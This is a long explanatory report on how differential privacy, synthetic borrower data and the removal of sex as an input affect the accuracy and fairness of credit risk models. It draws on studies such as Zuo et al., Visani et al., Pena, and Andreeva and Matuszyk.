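In an early test at the technology firm Synechron, private models predicted total loan losses almost as accurately as ordinary ones. Akkinepally and Sharma used about 39,000 LendingClub loans and compared the predicted total loss with the actual loss. Over eight runs, the ordinary models' predictions were about 15% too low on average and the private models' about 16% too low. The paper gives no ε, and the models made these predictions on the same loans used to train them. Errors on individual borrowers can also cancel in a total, so the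 test shows little about lending decisions.

The later studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Pena reports the loss in accuracy, while Amed and colleagues report it in concordance, which measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. Only 12.8% of the LendingClub borrowers defaulted, so a model could rank them much worse with little change in accuracy. A loss of 0.03 in accuracy therefore cannot be compared directly with a loss of 0.06 in concordance.

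The model is a more likely reason for the difference than the size of the dataset. In theory, private training loses less accuracy as the number of loans grows, yet Amed and colleagues had almost a hundred times as many loans as Pena and still lost a good deal of accuracy. If the network for LendingClub took 59 inputs and predicted 24 months, it had about 24,000 weights, and private training adds noise to each one. With batches of 32 and a noise standard deviation equal to the clipping limit, the noise in each step is about five times as long as the longest possible average gradient. For a logistic regression with 60 weights, it would be about a quarter as long. Much of the noise averages out over many steps, but the network has far more of it in each step.

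Amed and colleagues describe a single step size and batch size for all their experiments. Settings that suit ordinary training can work poorly for private training, so some of the accuracy loss in their table may come from the settings. Larger batches would have helped. Alrawajfeh and colleagues put 5% of the training records in each batch, which means thousands of people for a large dataset, and chose the step size separately for each dataset and privacy level.

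The studies cover very different levels of protection. Alrawajfeh and colleagues call privacy weak once μ reaches 0.6, where an attacker who starts with even odds is right at most 62% of the time. Pena's clearest result begins at an ε of 4, where the same attacker can be right up to 98% of the time. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark of private synthetic data, uses ε values up to 20, partly to allow comparison with earlier work, and describes the guarantee at such values as weaker. A lender that reads only "differentially private" in each paper could easily conclude that strong privacy reduces accuracy as little as weak privacy does.

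No study here reports how many applicants would cross a cut-off at an ε of 1 or less. A lender could find out by training the same model on its own loans with and without noise, tuning both versions, and counting the decisions that differ. It would have to repeat the count with several draws of the noise, because two private models trained on the same loans will not refuse exactly the same people.

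The lender's chosen ε covers one training run. Lenders retrain their models as the economy and their customers change, and if Anna's loan is in the data each time, her privacy losses add up. By simple addition, four runs a year at an ε of 1 could bring the total to as much as 4. Amed and colleagues point out that loan models need frequent retraining, which a limited privacy budget makes difficult. The guarantee may also cover one record instead of one person. If Anna has three loans in the file and the lender protects each of them at an ε of 1, her protection is only as strong as an ε of 3.

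## Accuracy of models trained on synthetic borrowers

A lender can also protect past borrowers by giving its analysts synthetic records instead of real ones. A model called a generator produces these records. If the lender trains the generator with differential privacy, it adds noise only during training, however many records it then draws.

### From real loans to invented ones

Suppose 200 of a lender's 1,000 past borrowers had missed a payment before they took out the loan, and 40 of them defaulted. Of the other 800, 24 defaulted. A simple generator stores three numbers: 20% of borrowers had missed a payment, 20% of those defaulted, and 3% of the rest did. To invent a borrower, it randomly picks whether the person had missed a payment, then whether they defaulted, using the default rate for that group. A worse generator might use the overall default rate of 6.4% for everyone. The share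 of borrowers with a missed payment and the overall default rate would still be about right, but a model trained on the output would predict the same risk for both groups.

Real files have dozens of columns, and lenders use more elaborate generators for them:

- A Gaussian copula converts every column to a bell curve and measures how closely each pair of columns moves together. It draws new rows with the same correlations and converts them back. It cannot represent a debt that is dangerous only when income is low.
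- A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. One turns random numbers into rows, and the other estimates whether a row is real. Training improves both until the second can no longer tell the difference. CTGAN is a widely used version for tables.
- A variational autoencoder compresses each real row into a few numbers and rebuilds the row from them. After training, the rebuilding half turns random numbers into new rows. TVAE is the version for tables.
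- A diffusion model adds noise to real rows until nothing recognisable remains, and a network learns to undo each step. Starting from pure noise, the network then produces new rows. TabDiff works this way.

The standard test of synthetic data is to train a model on synthetic records and test it on real ones. The lender sets some real loans aside and fits the generator to the rest. It trains one risk model on the generator's output and another on the real records, then compares the two on the loans it set aside. In *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (2025), the FCA's Synthetic Data Expert Group prefers this test to comparing averages and correlations. The group's members come from industry, academia and other regulators, and it does not speak for the FCA. It warns that the result can mislead if the real test data are biased or incomplete, as a lender's always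 are to some extent, because they leave out the people it refused.

### Six datasets and four generators

An early paper, *Using generative adversarial networks to synthesize artificial financial datasets* (2020), reported that models trained on GAN output performed as well as models trained on the original data. Later tests have been less encouraging. The most detailed is in *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation* (Zuo, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Three of its six datasets concern credit: 1,000 German loans, 30,000 Taiwanese card accounts and 150,000 borrowers from the public competition Give Me Some Credit. The others cover bank customers who left, customers who accepted a savings offer by telephone, and census incomes.

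The researchers also built private versions of CTGAN and TVAE, because earlier private versions leaked information that the stated privacy budget (ε) did not cover. In CTGAN, only the discriminator uses real records, so they add the noise there. In TVAE, both the encoder and decoder use real records, so the noise affects the whole model.

They trained a tuned gradient boosting model on each generator's output and measured its balanced accuracy on real records. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defaulters the model flags and the share of repayers it passes. A model that flags 40% of defaulters and passes 92% of repayers scores 0.66, while random guessing scores 0.5.

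| Balanced accuracy after training on | German loans | Taiwanese cards | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.686 | 0.658 | 0.594 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.533 | 0.546 | 0.502 |
| TabDiff | 0.614 | 0.642 | 0.583 |
| CTGAN | 0.507 | 0.609 | 0.628 |
| TVAE | 0.552 | 0.635 | 0.666 |
| Private CTGAN, ε = 10 | 0.505 | 0.613 | 0.591 |
| Private CTGAN, ε = 5 | 0.494 | 0.614 | 0.633 |
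| Private CTGAN, ε = 1 | 0.501 | 0.554 | 0.541 |
| Private TVAE, ε = 10 | 0.524 | 0.500 | 0.593 |
| Private TVAE, ε = 5 | 0.515 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Private TVAE, ε = 1 | 0.518 | 0.499 | 0.509 |

TabDiff lost little accuracy on the two larger credit datasets but much more on the German loans, where it had only 800 records to learn from. On the other three datasets it lost between 0.014 and 0.134. The German figures are rough because the test set held about 100 borrowers, and flagging one more of its about 30 bad risks raises the score by 0.017.

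On the Taiwanese credit card data, the redesigned CTGAN scored 0.673 with the noise switched off, so the redesign itself did not reduce accuracy. With noise added at an ε of 1, the score fell to 0.554, only about a third as far above guessing as the score from real records.

On Give Me Some Credit, models trained on CTGAN and TVAE output surprisingly scored higher than the model trained on real data. The measure probably explains part of this. Liashkov and colleagues report an AUC of 0.857 for gradient boosting on the same dataset, so a model trained on real records can rank these borrowers well. It scores only 0.594 here, probably because Zuo and colleagues used the software's default 50% cut-off, which few borrowers' PDs exceed. CTGAN's output contained five times too many defaulters, which raises every PD and puts more borrowers above the cut-off. A lender that sets its own cut-off would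 gain nothing from this. TVAE's output contained too few defaulters and still did better, perhaps because the few it produced were extreme cases that the model could flag with confidence. Without AUCs, it is impossible to tell how much any generator damaged the ranking.

### Why defaulters go missing

The share of defaulters in the synthetic files shows one source of the trouble.

| Defaulters, % | German loans | Taiwanese cards | Give Me Some Credit |
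|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 30.0 | 22.1 | 6.7 |
| Gaussian copula | 30.2 | 21.9 | 6.7 |
| TabDiff | 27.1 | 20.3 | 6.3 |
| CTGAN | 30.8 | 32.1 | 33.0 |
| TVAE | 12.7 | 14.6 | 1.9 |
| Private CTGAN, ε = 10 | 19.0 | 14.9 | 9.0 |
| Private CTGAN, ε = 5 | 3.5 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| Private CTGAN, ε = 1 | 32.9 | 19.8 | 4.1 |
| Private TVAE, ε = 10 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Private TVAE, ε = 5 | 25.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
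| Private TVAE, ε = 1 | 40.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

A generator is trained to resemble the file as a whole, so leaving out a small group hardly affects its training score. If 1.5% of borrowers default, a batch of 500 records contains only about seven defaulters. The noise added for privacy makes the problem worse, because it can be small relative to the combined influence of 493 repayers but larger than that of seven defaulters. On the Taiwanese card data, the private TVAE stopped producing defaulters at an ε of 5 and of 10. Researchers call this mode collapse, and it leaves a risk model with no defaults to learn from.

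CTGAN deliberately shows its networks rare values more often, and on Give Me Some Credit it overcorrected to 33%. A lender that knows the true default rate can repair the average PD by multiplying each borrower's odds of default by

(real defaulters / real repayers) ÷ (synthetic defaulters / synthetic repayers).

The correction multiplies the odds of default by 0.145, so a PD of 40% becomes 8.8%. It works only if the synthetic defaulters resemble real ones. Matching the default rate is not enough, since models trained on the Gaussian copula's output were close to guessing even though the copula reproduced that rate almost exactly.

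Zuo and colleagues also tried removing repayers at random until both outcomes were equally common, then fitting the generators again. This prevented the worst collapses, but the private generators remained weak. On the Taiwanese card data at an ε of 1, the private CTGAN scored 0.533, slightly less than before. The ordinary generators mostly improved, although the researchers ran each test only once. On Give Me Some Credit, models trained on balanced synthetic records scored between 0.751 and 0.782, while a model trained on the balanced real records scored 0.592. The real-data figure is probably a mistake, because synthetic records cannot contain more information about default than the records they come from.

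### Attacks that found nothing

The privacy test used pairs of generators, one trained with a borrower whose outcome had been deliberately made wrong and the other trained without that record. A classifier was then trained to tell which generator of the pair had produced a synthetic file. Across all 72 combinations of dataset and generator, it was right 41% to 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Most often it gave the same answer for every file.

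The attack's low success rate is weak evidence that the borrowers were safe. The attack did no better against generators without privacy protection than against private ones, so it could not detect a mathematically guaranteed difference in protection. It used only the frequency of each value in each column, which one borrower among thousands barely changes. Zuo and colleagues also conclude that a low success rate does not show that synthetic data protect people well.

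Many developers rely on a simpler check, the distance from each synthetic record to the closest real one. In the same study, this distance depended more on the dataset than on the generator. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) found that such checks consistently miss leaks, including cases in which a generator reproduced a value that only one person in the data had. For example, if Anna is the only borrower with a particular income, a synthetic record can contain that income but still be far from hers by this measure because every other column differs.

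*Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (Yavo, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that removes synthetic records too close to real ones and draws replacements. With moderate settings, the accuracy of models trained on the filtered data stayed within about 1% of their accuracy without filtering. But the filter has no formal privacy guarantee, and a record that shared only Anna's income would probably pass it.

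### Credit bureau records

Visani, Graffi and colleagues (2022), in *Enabling Synthetic Data adoption in regulated domains*, used data closer to a real lender's. Most of them worked at CRIF, an Italian company that runs a credit bureau. They fitted four generators, without tuning, to 138,273 bureau records and tested on another 59,261. Bad payers made up 1.49% of the records used for fitting.

AUC fell by 0.08 on average when gradient boosting and a neural network were trained on synthetic records from the two best generators, both GANs. Visani and colleagues called the AUCs similar, although the loss is larger than the 0.05 gap between logistic regression and the best model of 2026. They still judged the data unfit for building models, because the predictions for individual people differed too much. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of predictions have the same pattern, the GANs scored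 0.46 and TVAE 0.09. A model trained on synthetic records could therefore easily give an applicant near the cut-off a different decision.

They considered the files safe to share, based on tests of closeness to real records and signs of overfitting. Those tests have the weakness described above. The GANs scored 0.99 on the test for copied rows, which seems to mean that about 1% of the synthetic records, or some 1,400, exactly matched a real borrower. Many of these matches may be coincidences among people with ordinary values, but a lender should check them before releasing such a file.

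### Private generators that count

Zuo and colleagues left out marginal-based methods, a family of private generators that often does better. These methods count how often combinations of values occur in small groups of columns, add noise to the counts and build a synthetic file that matches the noisy counts. In the example of 1,000 borrowers, noise with a scale of 1 might change the count of late payers who defaulted from 40 to 39 or 42, and late payers would still look much riskier than the rest. But a file with 20 columns has 190 pairs of columns, too many to measure accurately on a small privacy budget, so the software measures only the combinations that seem most informative.

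*Assessment of Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Utility and Fairness* (Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) tested marginal-based methods and GANs on census and criminal reoffending records. When ε was above 5, logistic regression trained on the best marginal-based output reached an AUC of 0.684, the same as with real data, and the marginal-based methods beat the GANs. Privacy protection is weak at such values of ε, and the reoffending records had only three input columns, which suits methods based on small tables. *Where to Intervene?* also describes marginal-based methods as consistently strong on tabular data.

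Marginal methods may do less well on loan files. *CoRTeC* (2026) notes that they miss patterns involving many columns at once, such as a risk that rises only for people with a recent missed payment, a new job and a nearly exhausted credit limit. According to *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025), their lead over neural networks comes mainly from test data whose columns are only loosely related, and neural networks compete well when the columns are closely related. Income, credit limit, balance and monthly repayment are usually closely related in a loan file, so a lender would have to try both kinds of method on its own data.

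### Adding invented rows to real ones

Some lenders add synthetic borrowers to real ones to get more training data rather than to protect privacy. The FCA's expert group says in *Using Synthetic Data in Financial Services* (2024) that synthetic cases work well for card fraud, where fewer than 0.2% of transactions are fraudulent, as long as they supplement the real ones. The group gives no measurements, and for credit scoring it cautions that "one cannot create information from nothing".

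PaMIR, the benchmark by Liashkov and colleagues, includes a program that measures the effect of adding synthetic rows. It refits the generator on each training portion and never on the test loans. Otherwise, the synthetic rows could carry information from the test loans and look more useful than they are. The program also counts synthetic rows that exactly copy a test loan.

So far the researchers have only checked that the program works. They used 1,000 German loans and two crude generators with known faults. One copied real rows with small random changes, and the other drew every column independently. The program added 1,867 synthetic loans to each training set of 800 real ones, and AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.744. The fall may be due to chance, because the change varied widely between the five test portions and AUC rose in two of them. Better generators might also give better results. The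 company behind PaMIR also develops generators but did not test them here.

The check exposed a problem with a popular quality score. The generator that drew each column independently scored 0.95, while the one that kept the relationships between columns scored 0.85. A lender that chose its generator by this score would have picked the data least useful for training a risk model.

### What lenders can use synthetic records for

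The evidence supports using synthetic records to test software. To test a program that imports credit applications, the records need the right columns, formats and awkward cases, but errors in their default rate matter little. The FCA's expert group accepts that data for internal testing can be less precise.

A lender can reasonably share a synthetic sample with an outside developer, but it should use a private generator with a small ε or control who sees the file, because failed attacks and distance checks do not prove that the sample is safe. Analysts can explore the sample for rough patterns if somebody first compares it with the real data. In tests by Visani and colleagues, CTGAN almost perfectly preserved which columns best predict default, while the Gaussian copula lost this information entirely.

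The evidence does not support using synthetic records alone to train the model that decides on applications, or to set prices and cut-offs. It also does not yet support adding them to a small loan file to improve a credit model. A lender can avoid most of the accuracy loss by letting analysts write and debug their code on synthetic borrowers, then running that code on the real records inside its own systems. The model then learns from real defaults, and the lender can add noise at that stage if it intends to share the model.

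## Who bears the loss of accuracy

A private model can lose very little accuracy overall and still reverse the decision for some applicants. Most of these applicants are close to the cut-off. Some may also belong to groups whose records had too little influence on the model to stand out from the noise.

### Small errors near the cut-off

The lender that earns 100 on a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default refuses anyone with a PD above 10%. If noise in training shifts applicants' PDs by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one percentage point, an applicant whose PD would have been 9% is refused about 16% of the time, whenever the error exceeds one standard deviation upwards. An applicant at 5% is refused about three times in ten million, because the error would have to exceed five standard deviations.

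| PD without noise | Lender's average profit on the loan | Chance of refusal, error of 1 point | Chance of refusal, error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | Almost 0 | 0.6% |
| 8% | 20 | 2% | 16% |
| 9% | 10 | 16% | 31% |
| 11% | −10 | 84% | 69% |
| 15% | −50 | Almost 100% | 99% |

The noise also gives an applicant at 11% a 16% chance of getting a loan that the lender would otherwise have refused. The applicant may benefit from the loan or may be unable to repay it.

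If applicants are spread evenly around the cut-off, the number of changed decisions is about

0.8 × error in percentage points × applicants per percentage point,

because the average size of a normally distributed error is 0.8 of its standard deviation. With 20 applicants per percentage point and an error of one point, 16 decisions change. Eight people lose a loan and eight gain one. These mistakes cost the lender only about 100 in total, because it expects to earn or lose very little on anyone so close to the cut-off. The eight people it wrongly refuses go without credit or look for it elsewhere, so the lender's accounts are a poor guide to the harm.

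The formula also shows how a group can suffer more even if the model is equally accurate for everyone. If one town has 60 applicants per percentage point of PD near 10% and another has 20, the same error changes 48 decisions in the first town and 16 in the second.

These chances describe what would happen if the lender trained the model many times. In practice the lender trains it once, and the error stays the same until the lender retrains it. Until then, everyone with the same details as Ben gets the same wrong PD, and applying again does not help.

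### How clipping and noise affect small groups

Private training limits each borrower's influence on the model and then adds the same amount of noise whoever is in the data. Suppose the limit is 1, the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 1, and a batch holds 980 borrowers with long credit histories and 20 newcomers to the country. If every borrower pushes the weight that matters most for their own group by 0.5, the total push is 490 for the established borrowers and 10 for the newcomers. The noise is about 0.2% of the established borrowers' total and 10% of the newcomers'. In a batch of 50 with a single newcomer, the noise would be twice as large as that newcomer's push.

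Clipping can make this worse. A model trained mostly on established borrowers predicts poorly for new ones, so the new borrowers' gradients are large and clipping shrinks them most.

The early evidence came from image and text models. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a neural network to read handwritten digits using only 500 8s and about 6,000 of each other digit. Without differential privacy, the network recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. Either clipping the gradients or adding noise, without the other, lowered the figure for 8s to 93%. Doing both, at an ε of about 6, lowered it to 77%, while the figure for 2s was still 98%. The combined loss was larger than the separate losses would suggest because clipping had shrunk the gradients for 8s to about the size of the noise.

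Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but used more of the privacy budget. The researchers saw similar patterns for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English, and concluded that groups the ordinary model already served badly tended to lose the most accuracy.

### Majorities can lose more

Xu, Du and Wu (2020) soon contradicted that conclusion in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, where they repeated the digit experiment and also trained private logistic regressions to predict income from American and Dutch census records.

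| Data and ε | Group | Records | Accuracy without privacy | Points lost with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6.55 | 8s | 500 | 92.9% | 68.1 |
| | 2s | 5,958 | 99.0% | 7.1 |
| American census, 3.1 | Men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| | Women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 2.8 |
| Dutch census, 2.66 | Men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 15.3 |
| | Women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 4.7 |

Accuracy on the rare digit was even lower than before, possibly because the network learned in smaller steps and had not finished learning when training stopped. In both censuses, however, accuracy fell more for men than for women. Men were the majority in the American data and about half of the Dutch data, where the ordinary model had also predicted their incomes better than women's.

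What the losing groups had in common was large gradients. Xu and colleagues showed that the error in a group's average gradient is at most

(limit / ε + total length clipped from the group's gradients) / number of group members in the batch.

Noise reduces accuracy more for small groups. Clipping can greatly reduce accuracy for a group of any size if its members are hard to predict. A lender therefore cannot assume that a group will avoid a large loss of accuracy just because it has many borrowers in the data.

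Xu and colleagues proposed giving each group its own clipping limit, with higher limits for groups in which more people exceed a basic limit. In their tests this made the groups' losses more equal. The lender has to know which group each past borrower belongs to, even if the model doesn't use that information. The lender also has to match the noise to the highest limit, so the other groups get more protection than they need.

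In later work, Yang and colleagues found that groups with larger gradients leak more, and they used separate clipping limits to make the leakage more equal. A lender would have to clip such a group's gradients harder to protect it better, but less to preserve its accuracy, so it probably cannot equalise both leakage and accuracy with the same limits.

### Recent tests on tables

Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, measured losses of accuracy on the kind of tables lenders use. They divided the people in each dataset into four groups by a protected attribute and by outcome. In a test with 2,500 synthetic records, the smallest group had about 50. A private random forest was 25 percentage points less accurate for that group than an ordinary forest, while accuracy for the other three changed by about two points or less.

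The test closest to lending used a bank's records of which customers had accepted a savings offer. It measured how a private neural network's accuracy changed with an ε of 8.

| Customers | Accepted the offer | Declined the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | −48.7 points | +12.9 points |
| 25 and over | −43.6 points | +4.0 points |

The paper reports that privileged groups lost the most accuracy, but by its definitions the largest losses fell on customers of both ages who had accepted the offer. Few customers accepted, and the private network apparently learned to predict "no" for nearly everybody. In loan data, the rare outcome is default, so a similar model would miss both young and old defaulters, although it might still rank people reasonably well. The network also trained on batches of only 64 people, which makes noise more damaging. The datasets include the 1,000 German loans, but the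 tables on private training give no results for them.

Small groups also have the most to gain from privacy. Suleymanov and colleagues found that members of small groups were generally the easiest targets for membership attacks. Removing one person takes away 2% of the training data on a group of 50, but only 0.02% of the data on a group of 5,000. A lender that exempted small groups from the noise to keep its predictions accurate would expose the people who are easiest to detect.

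### Unequal losses on credit data

Pena looked for such effects in the tests of private trees and logistic regression described earlier, including the home-equity data. For every column, Pena split people into groups by value, such as bands of credit use, and compared each group's accuracy at three values of ε (0.16, 1.44 and 3.79) with its accuracy when the same method added almost no noise. Pena counted a group's loss as disparate if it was at least ten times the other groups' losses.

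Few losses met that test. More often, one band lost at most a tenth as much accuracy as the others. Many of the unequal losses appeared where heavy noise cut accuracy to about 50% for everyone, so the bands that the model had predicted best lost the most.

The tenfold threshold can miss large differences between groups. If most groups lose one point of accuracy and one group loses nine, the lender makes 90 more mistakes per 1,000 people in that group and 10 more per 1,000 in the others, but the test does not detect a disparity. The threshold also becomes harder to reach as the overall loss grows. If a model is right 70% of the time and guessing would be right 50% of the time, no group can lose more than about 20 points, so no group can reach the threshold when most groups lose three. When losses are tiny, the threshold is easy to reach, and a loss of half a point counts as disparate if the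 other groups lose 0.05.

Pena credits the threshold to Xu and colleagues, but it would not have flagged any of the losses in their table. Accuracy fell 2.6 times as much for men as for women in the American census data, and 3.3 times as much in the Dutch data. Even for the 8s, which the private network mostly failed to recognise, accuracy fell only 9.6 times as much as for the 2s.

Pena's result therefore rules out many extreme differences on these datasets but not twofold or fivefold ones. It also provides little evidence about sex or race in lending, because the home-equity data include neither. A lender repeating the test should report the size of each group's loss and count the decisions that change at its own cut-off.

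### Thin credit files

Some groups get less accurate predictions even if the lender adds no noise. Blattner and Nelson measured this in the United States using TransUnion's anonymised credit records for 50 million consumers. They linked the records to property deeds, a marketing company's data on income and ethnicity, and information about nearly 7,000 mortgage lenders.

The study estimated how risky the refused applicants were by checking whether they fell behind on other debts, such as car loans. Among people who do get a mortgage, this is a good predictor of mortgage default. On this measure, a widely used credit score had an AUC 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income applicants than for others. If the AUC were 0.80 for the other applicants, the gap would be about 0.06 to 0.07, which is larger than the gap between logistic regression and the best model in the comparison by Baesens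 and colleagues.

Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and gave minority borrowers more weight in training, using both logistic regression and machine learning with hundreds of variables, but neither change narrowed the gap in accuracy much. Differences in credit files explained about half of the gap. Minority and low-income applicants had fewer loans, shorter histories, less variety in their accounts and more past defaults. Most of the rest arose among people with no recorded default, whose files contain little that a lender could use to tell them apart.

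The researchers estimated the effect on approvals with a model of a mortgage lender. Their estimate relies on American banks lending more just before regulators examine whether they serve all parts of their communities. The extra borrowers are people the bank would otherwise have narrowly refused. If its screening were worthless, they would default as often as its average borrower. The more their default rate exceeds the average, the more informative the screening must be.

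In the model, the estimated standard deviation of the noise in minority applicants' scores was 2.2 times that for other applicants. If true risk varies equally within both groups, a lender that gives a non-minority applicant's score a weight of 0.8 should give a minority applicant's score a weight of only about 0.45 and put the remaining weight on the minority group's average.

Blattner and Nelson calculated that about half of the gap in mortgage approvals would disappear if credit scores were equally precise for minority and other applicants. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders should have approved given their true risk. The calculation leaves out interest rates and holds each group's true default risk constant, so it describes a hypothetical market. Nobody has shown how to make a thin credit file as informative as a long one.

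The study does not show that privacy noise would widen the gap. If a lender added independent noise to every score, with a tenth of the variance of the true risks, the weight would fall from 0.80 to 0.74 for the better-served group and from 0.45 to 0.43 for the other, because extra noise matters less where scores are already unreliable. The gap would widen if private training caused larger errors for people with thin files. That is plausible because their records are unusual and there are often few of them, but none of these studies tested it on bureau data.

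### How British lenders might respond

Even a small loss of accuracy could lead a lender to change its policy. Pena interviewed seven people about the British credit industry and asked how lenders would react to differentially private risk models. Four worked or had worked for lenders, and only two already knew about differential privacy. After a short explanation, they discussed three hypothetical patterns of accuracy loss: the groups with the worst predictions lost the most accuracy, the groups with the best predictions lost the most, or the losses were random.

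They agreed that unequal losses of accuracy would harm some consumers more than others, but not on which pattern of losses was best. One was most worried by random losses, because the people who check a lender's models expect risk to rise steadily from one group to the next. Another saw a case both for spreading mistakes at random and for sparing the people they would hurt most.

Pena concluded that no lender would want to be the first to use the method, because a rival with more accurate scores could win the good customers that the private model refused. This disadvantage would disappear if every lender used the method, but the interviewees thought that only the FCA could make that happen. The regulator sets broad principles rather than prescribing technology, and it would be unlikely to encourage a method that might make credit harder to get. Lenders would also have to train staff and rebuild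 models for a benefit they found hard to value, so Pena doubted that they would adopt the method even if it didn't reduce their profits.

If lenders did adopt it, their caution could do more harm than the noise. In the example with 20 applicants per percentage point, an error of one point causes eight wrongful refusals. If the lender also lowers its cut-off from 10% to 9% as a safety margin, it refuses about 20 more people. An applicant with a true PD of 9% then has a 50% chance of refusal instead of 16%.

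The interviews help explain how lenders think, but seven people cannot represent the industry. Pena found the first through personal contacts, who then suggested others, and all seven were reacting to hypothetical losses.

### What consumers preferred

Pena also ran five focus groups of four people each. The participants played a board game in which four invented people applied for credit. Dice rolls represented the noise by changing each applicant's risk score, and a card showed which products the new score allowed. Each turn also had a one in twenty chance of a data leak, which might reveal an applicant's chronic illness or that a child was transgender.

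Most participants valued better credit options more than extra privacy. One said, "I don't think my data is that interesting", and feared paying more interest every time in order to hide it. Others would accept small changes to their scores, and a couple thought protection from a leak was worth a change of any size. If the changes had to be unequal, most wanted the larger ones to fall on low-risk applicants, who would still get good offers. Some preferred the same range of changes for everybody because it treated people alike.

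In the game, Adam, a well-paid data scientist with a low risk score, usually kept his original offer. Mohamed, a new graduate, and Natasha, a divorced mother of two, had middling scores near the boundaries between products and usually lost theirs.

However, the dice in the game added noise to each applicant's score, whereas the method Pena had tested on credit data added noise during training. Noise in the scores has to be far larger for the same ε, so the game probably made privacy seem to reduce accuracy more than it has to. Some participants expected people to keep applying until they got a lucky roll, but that would not work with a privately trained model unless the lender retrained it between applications.

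The benefit was also misleading, because private training does not stop a thief from copying the lender's customer files. Pena acknowledges that the leak in the game should have matched the real guarantee more closely. The game had only 20 participants, all recruited locally, who discussed the choice in groups. The results suggest that many people would resist random changes to their own scores, but they do not show whether people would accept a small loss of accuracy to protect past borrowers' records.

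## Removing sex and race from credit models

The effect of leaving sex or race out of a credit model varies. Sometimes nothing changes, because the attribute did not help predict default once the rest of the file was considered. Sometimes other variables that carry much of the same information stand in for it. And sometimes the model overstates the risk of one group and understates that of another.

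### Nurses and drivers

Suppose 2,000 applicants have identical incomes, debts and repayment records. Of the 1,000 women, 800 are nurses and 200 are drivers. Of the 1,000 men, 200 are nurses and 800 are drivers.

If nurses default less often than drivers, and men and women in the same job default equally often, a model that includes occupation loses no accuracy when the lender removes sex as an input. Women still get lower predicted probabilities of default on average, because more women than men are nurses.

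Now suppose that 8% of the women and 12% of the men would default, whatever their job. The lender again earns 100 on a repaid loan, loses 900 on a default and has a cut-off of 10%.

| The model uses | PD, female nurses | PD, female drivers | PD, male nurses | PD, male drivers | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and occupation | 8% | 8% | 12% | 12% | 20,000 |
| Occupation only | 8.8% | 11.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 12,000 |
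| Neither | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

When sex is removed from the model, occupation acts as a proxy for it. Most nurses are women, so nurses get lower estimated probabilities of default than drivers, and the lender keeps more than half of its profit. But it now refuses 200 female drivers who are as safe as other women, and lends at a loss to 200 male nurses.

The PDs are still right on average for nurses, for drivers and for all 2,000 applicants. But they are too high for women, whose PDs average 9.3% although 8% would default, and too low for men, whose PDs average 10.7% although 12% would. A lender could not discover this error without knowing which applicants were women.

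Deleting occupation as well would hide sex completely in this example, but it would increase the error for women. In a real credit file, it would probably not hide sex, because many weaker proxies would remain. An Oxford Law Blogs (2023) summary of a legal paper argues that deleting single neutral variables achieves little, because models use others that predict the same outcome.

### Car loans with and without sex

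Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences*, studied about 79,000 car loans that a large European bank made between 2003 and 2009. Women took out about 27% of the loans, and 1.3% of the women missed two monthly payments in a row, compared with 1.8% of the men. The researchers trained logistic regressions with and without sex as a predictor on four-fifths of the loans and tested them on the rest.

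In the model that included sex, a woman's odds of missing two payments were 37% lower than those of a man whose other details were the same. Removing sex changed the weights of the remaining variables. The table shows how much each characteristic multiplied the odds.

| Characteristic | Model with sex | Model without sex |
|---|---|---|
| Job done mostly by women, compared with a neutral job | 0.60 | 0.54 |
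| Widowed, compared with married | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Divorced, compared with married | 7.1 | 6.3 |

In this bank's files, women were more likely than men to be widowed, divorced or in a job done mostly by women. When sex was removed from the model, it rated everyone in these categories as safer because the women in them were lower risk. A woman in a typically female job therefore kept part of her advantage, while a man in the same job gained an advantage that his own risk did not justify. A woman in a neutral job got no such benefit.

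The AUC on the test loans was 0.8901 with sex in the model and 0.8898 without it, a difference well within chance. Including sex would have changed the bank's decisions much more. Andreeva and Matuszyk looked at unmarried customers, because husbands often apply on behalf of married couples, and assumed that the bank refused the riskiest 60%. The model without sex refused 54% of the women and 65% of the men, while the model with sex refused 45% of the women and 71% of the men. Using sex would therefore have meant about 90 more loans for every 1,000 unmarried women.

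That figure probably overstates what would happen at a real bank, because the researchers applied a high refusal rate to customers the bank had already accepted. It still shows why a lender can be indifferent to a change that matters a great deal to its applicants. The test set contained only 267 bad loans, and sex added little to the overall ranking.

Removing the proxies as well made the ranking less accurate. When Andreeva and Matuszyk dropped marital status, income and occupation along with sex, AUC fell to 0.8813, and dropping the number of children too lowered it to 0.8789. The total loss of 0.011 is about a fifth of the gap between logistic regression and the best model in the comparison by Baesens and colleagues.

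Training a separate model for each sex showed that having three or more children tripled a woman's odds of missing payments but made no clear difference to a man's. A single logistic regression trained mostly on men could not capture this difference. Together, the two models had an AUC of 0.8943, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

Proxies had a similar effect in EU car insurance. The EU's highest court ended sex-based insurance pricing in 2011, but Andreeva and Matuszyk report that men and women went on paying different premiums because insurers could still use variables such as profession.

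### Loans in Germany, credit cards in Taiwan

Women are not the safer group in every dataset. In the set of 1,000 German loans, 35% of the women and 28% of the men were bad risks. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) trained six kinds of model on these loans, with and without sex as an input.

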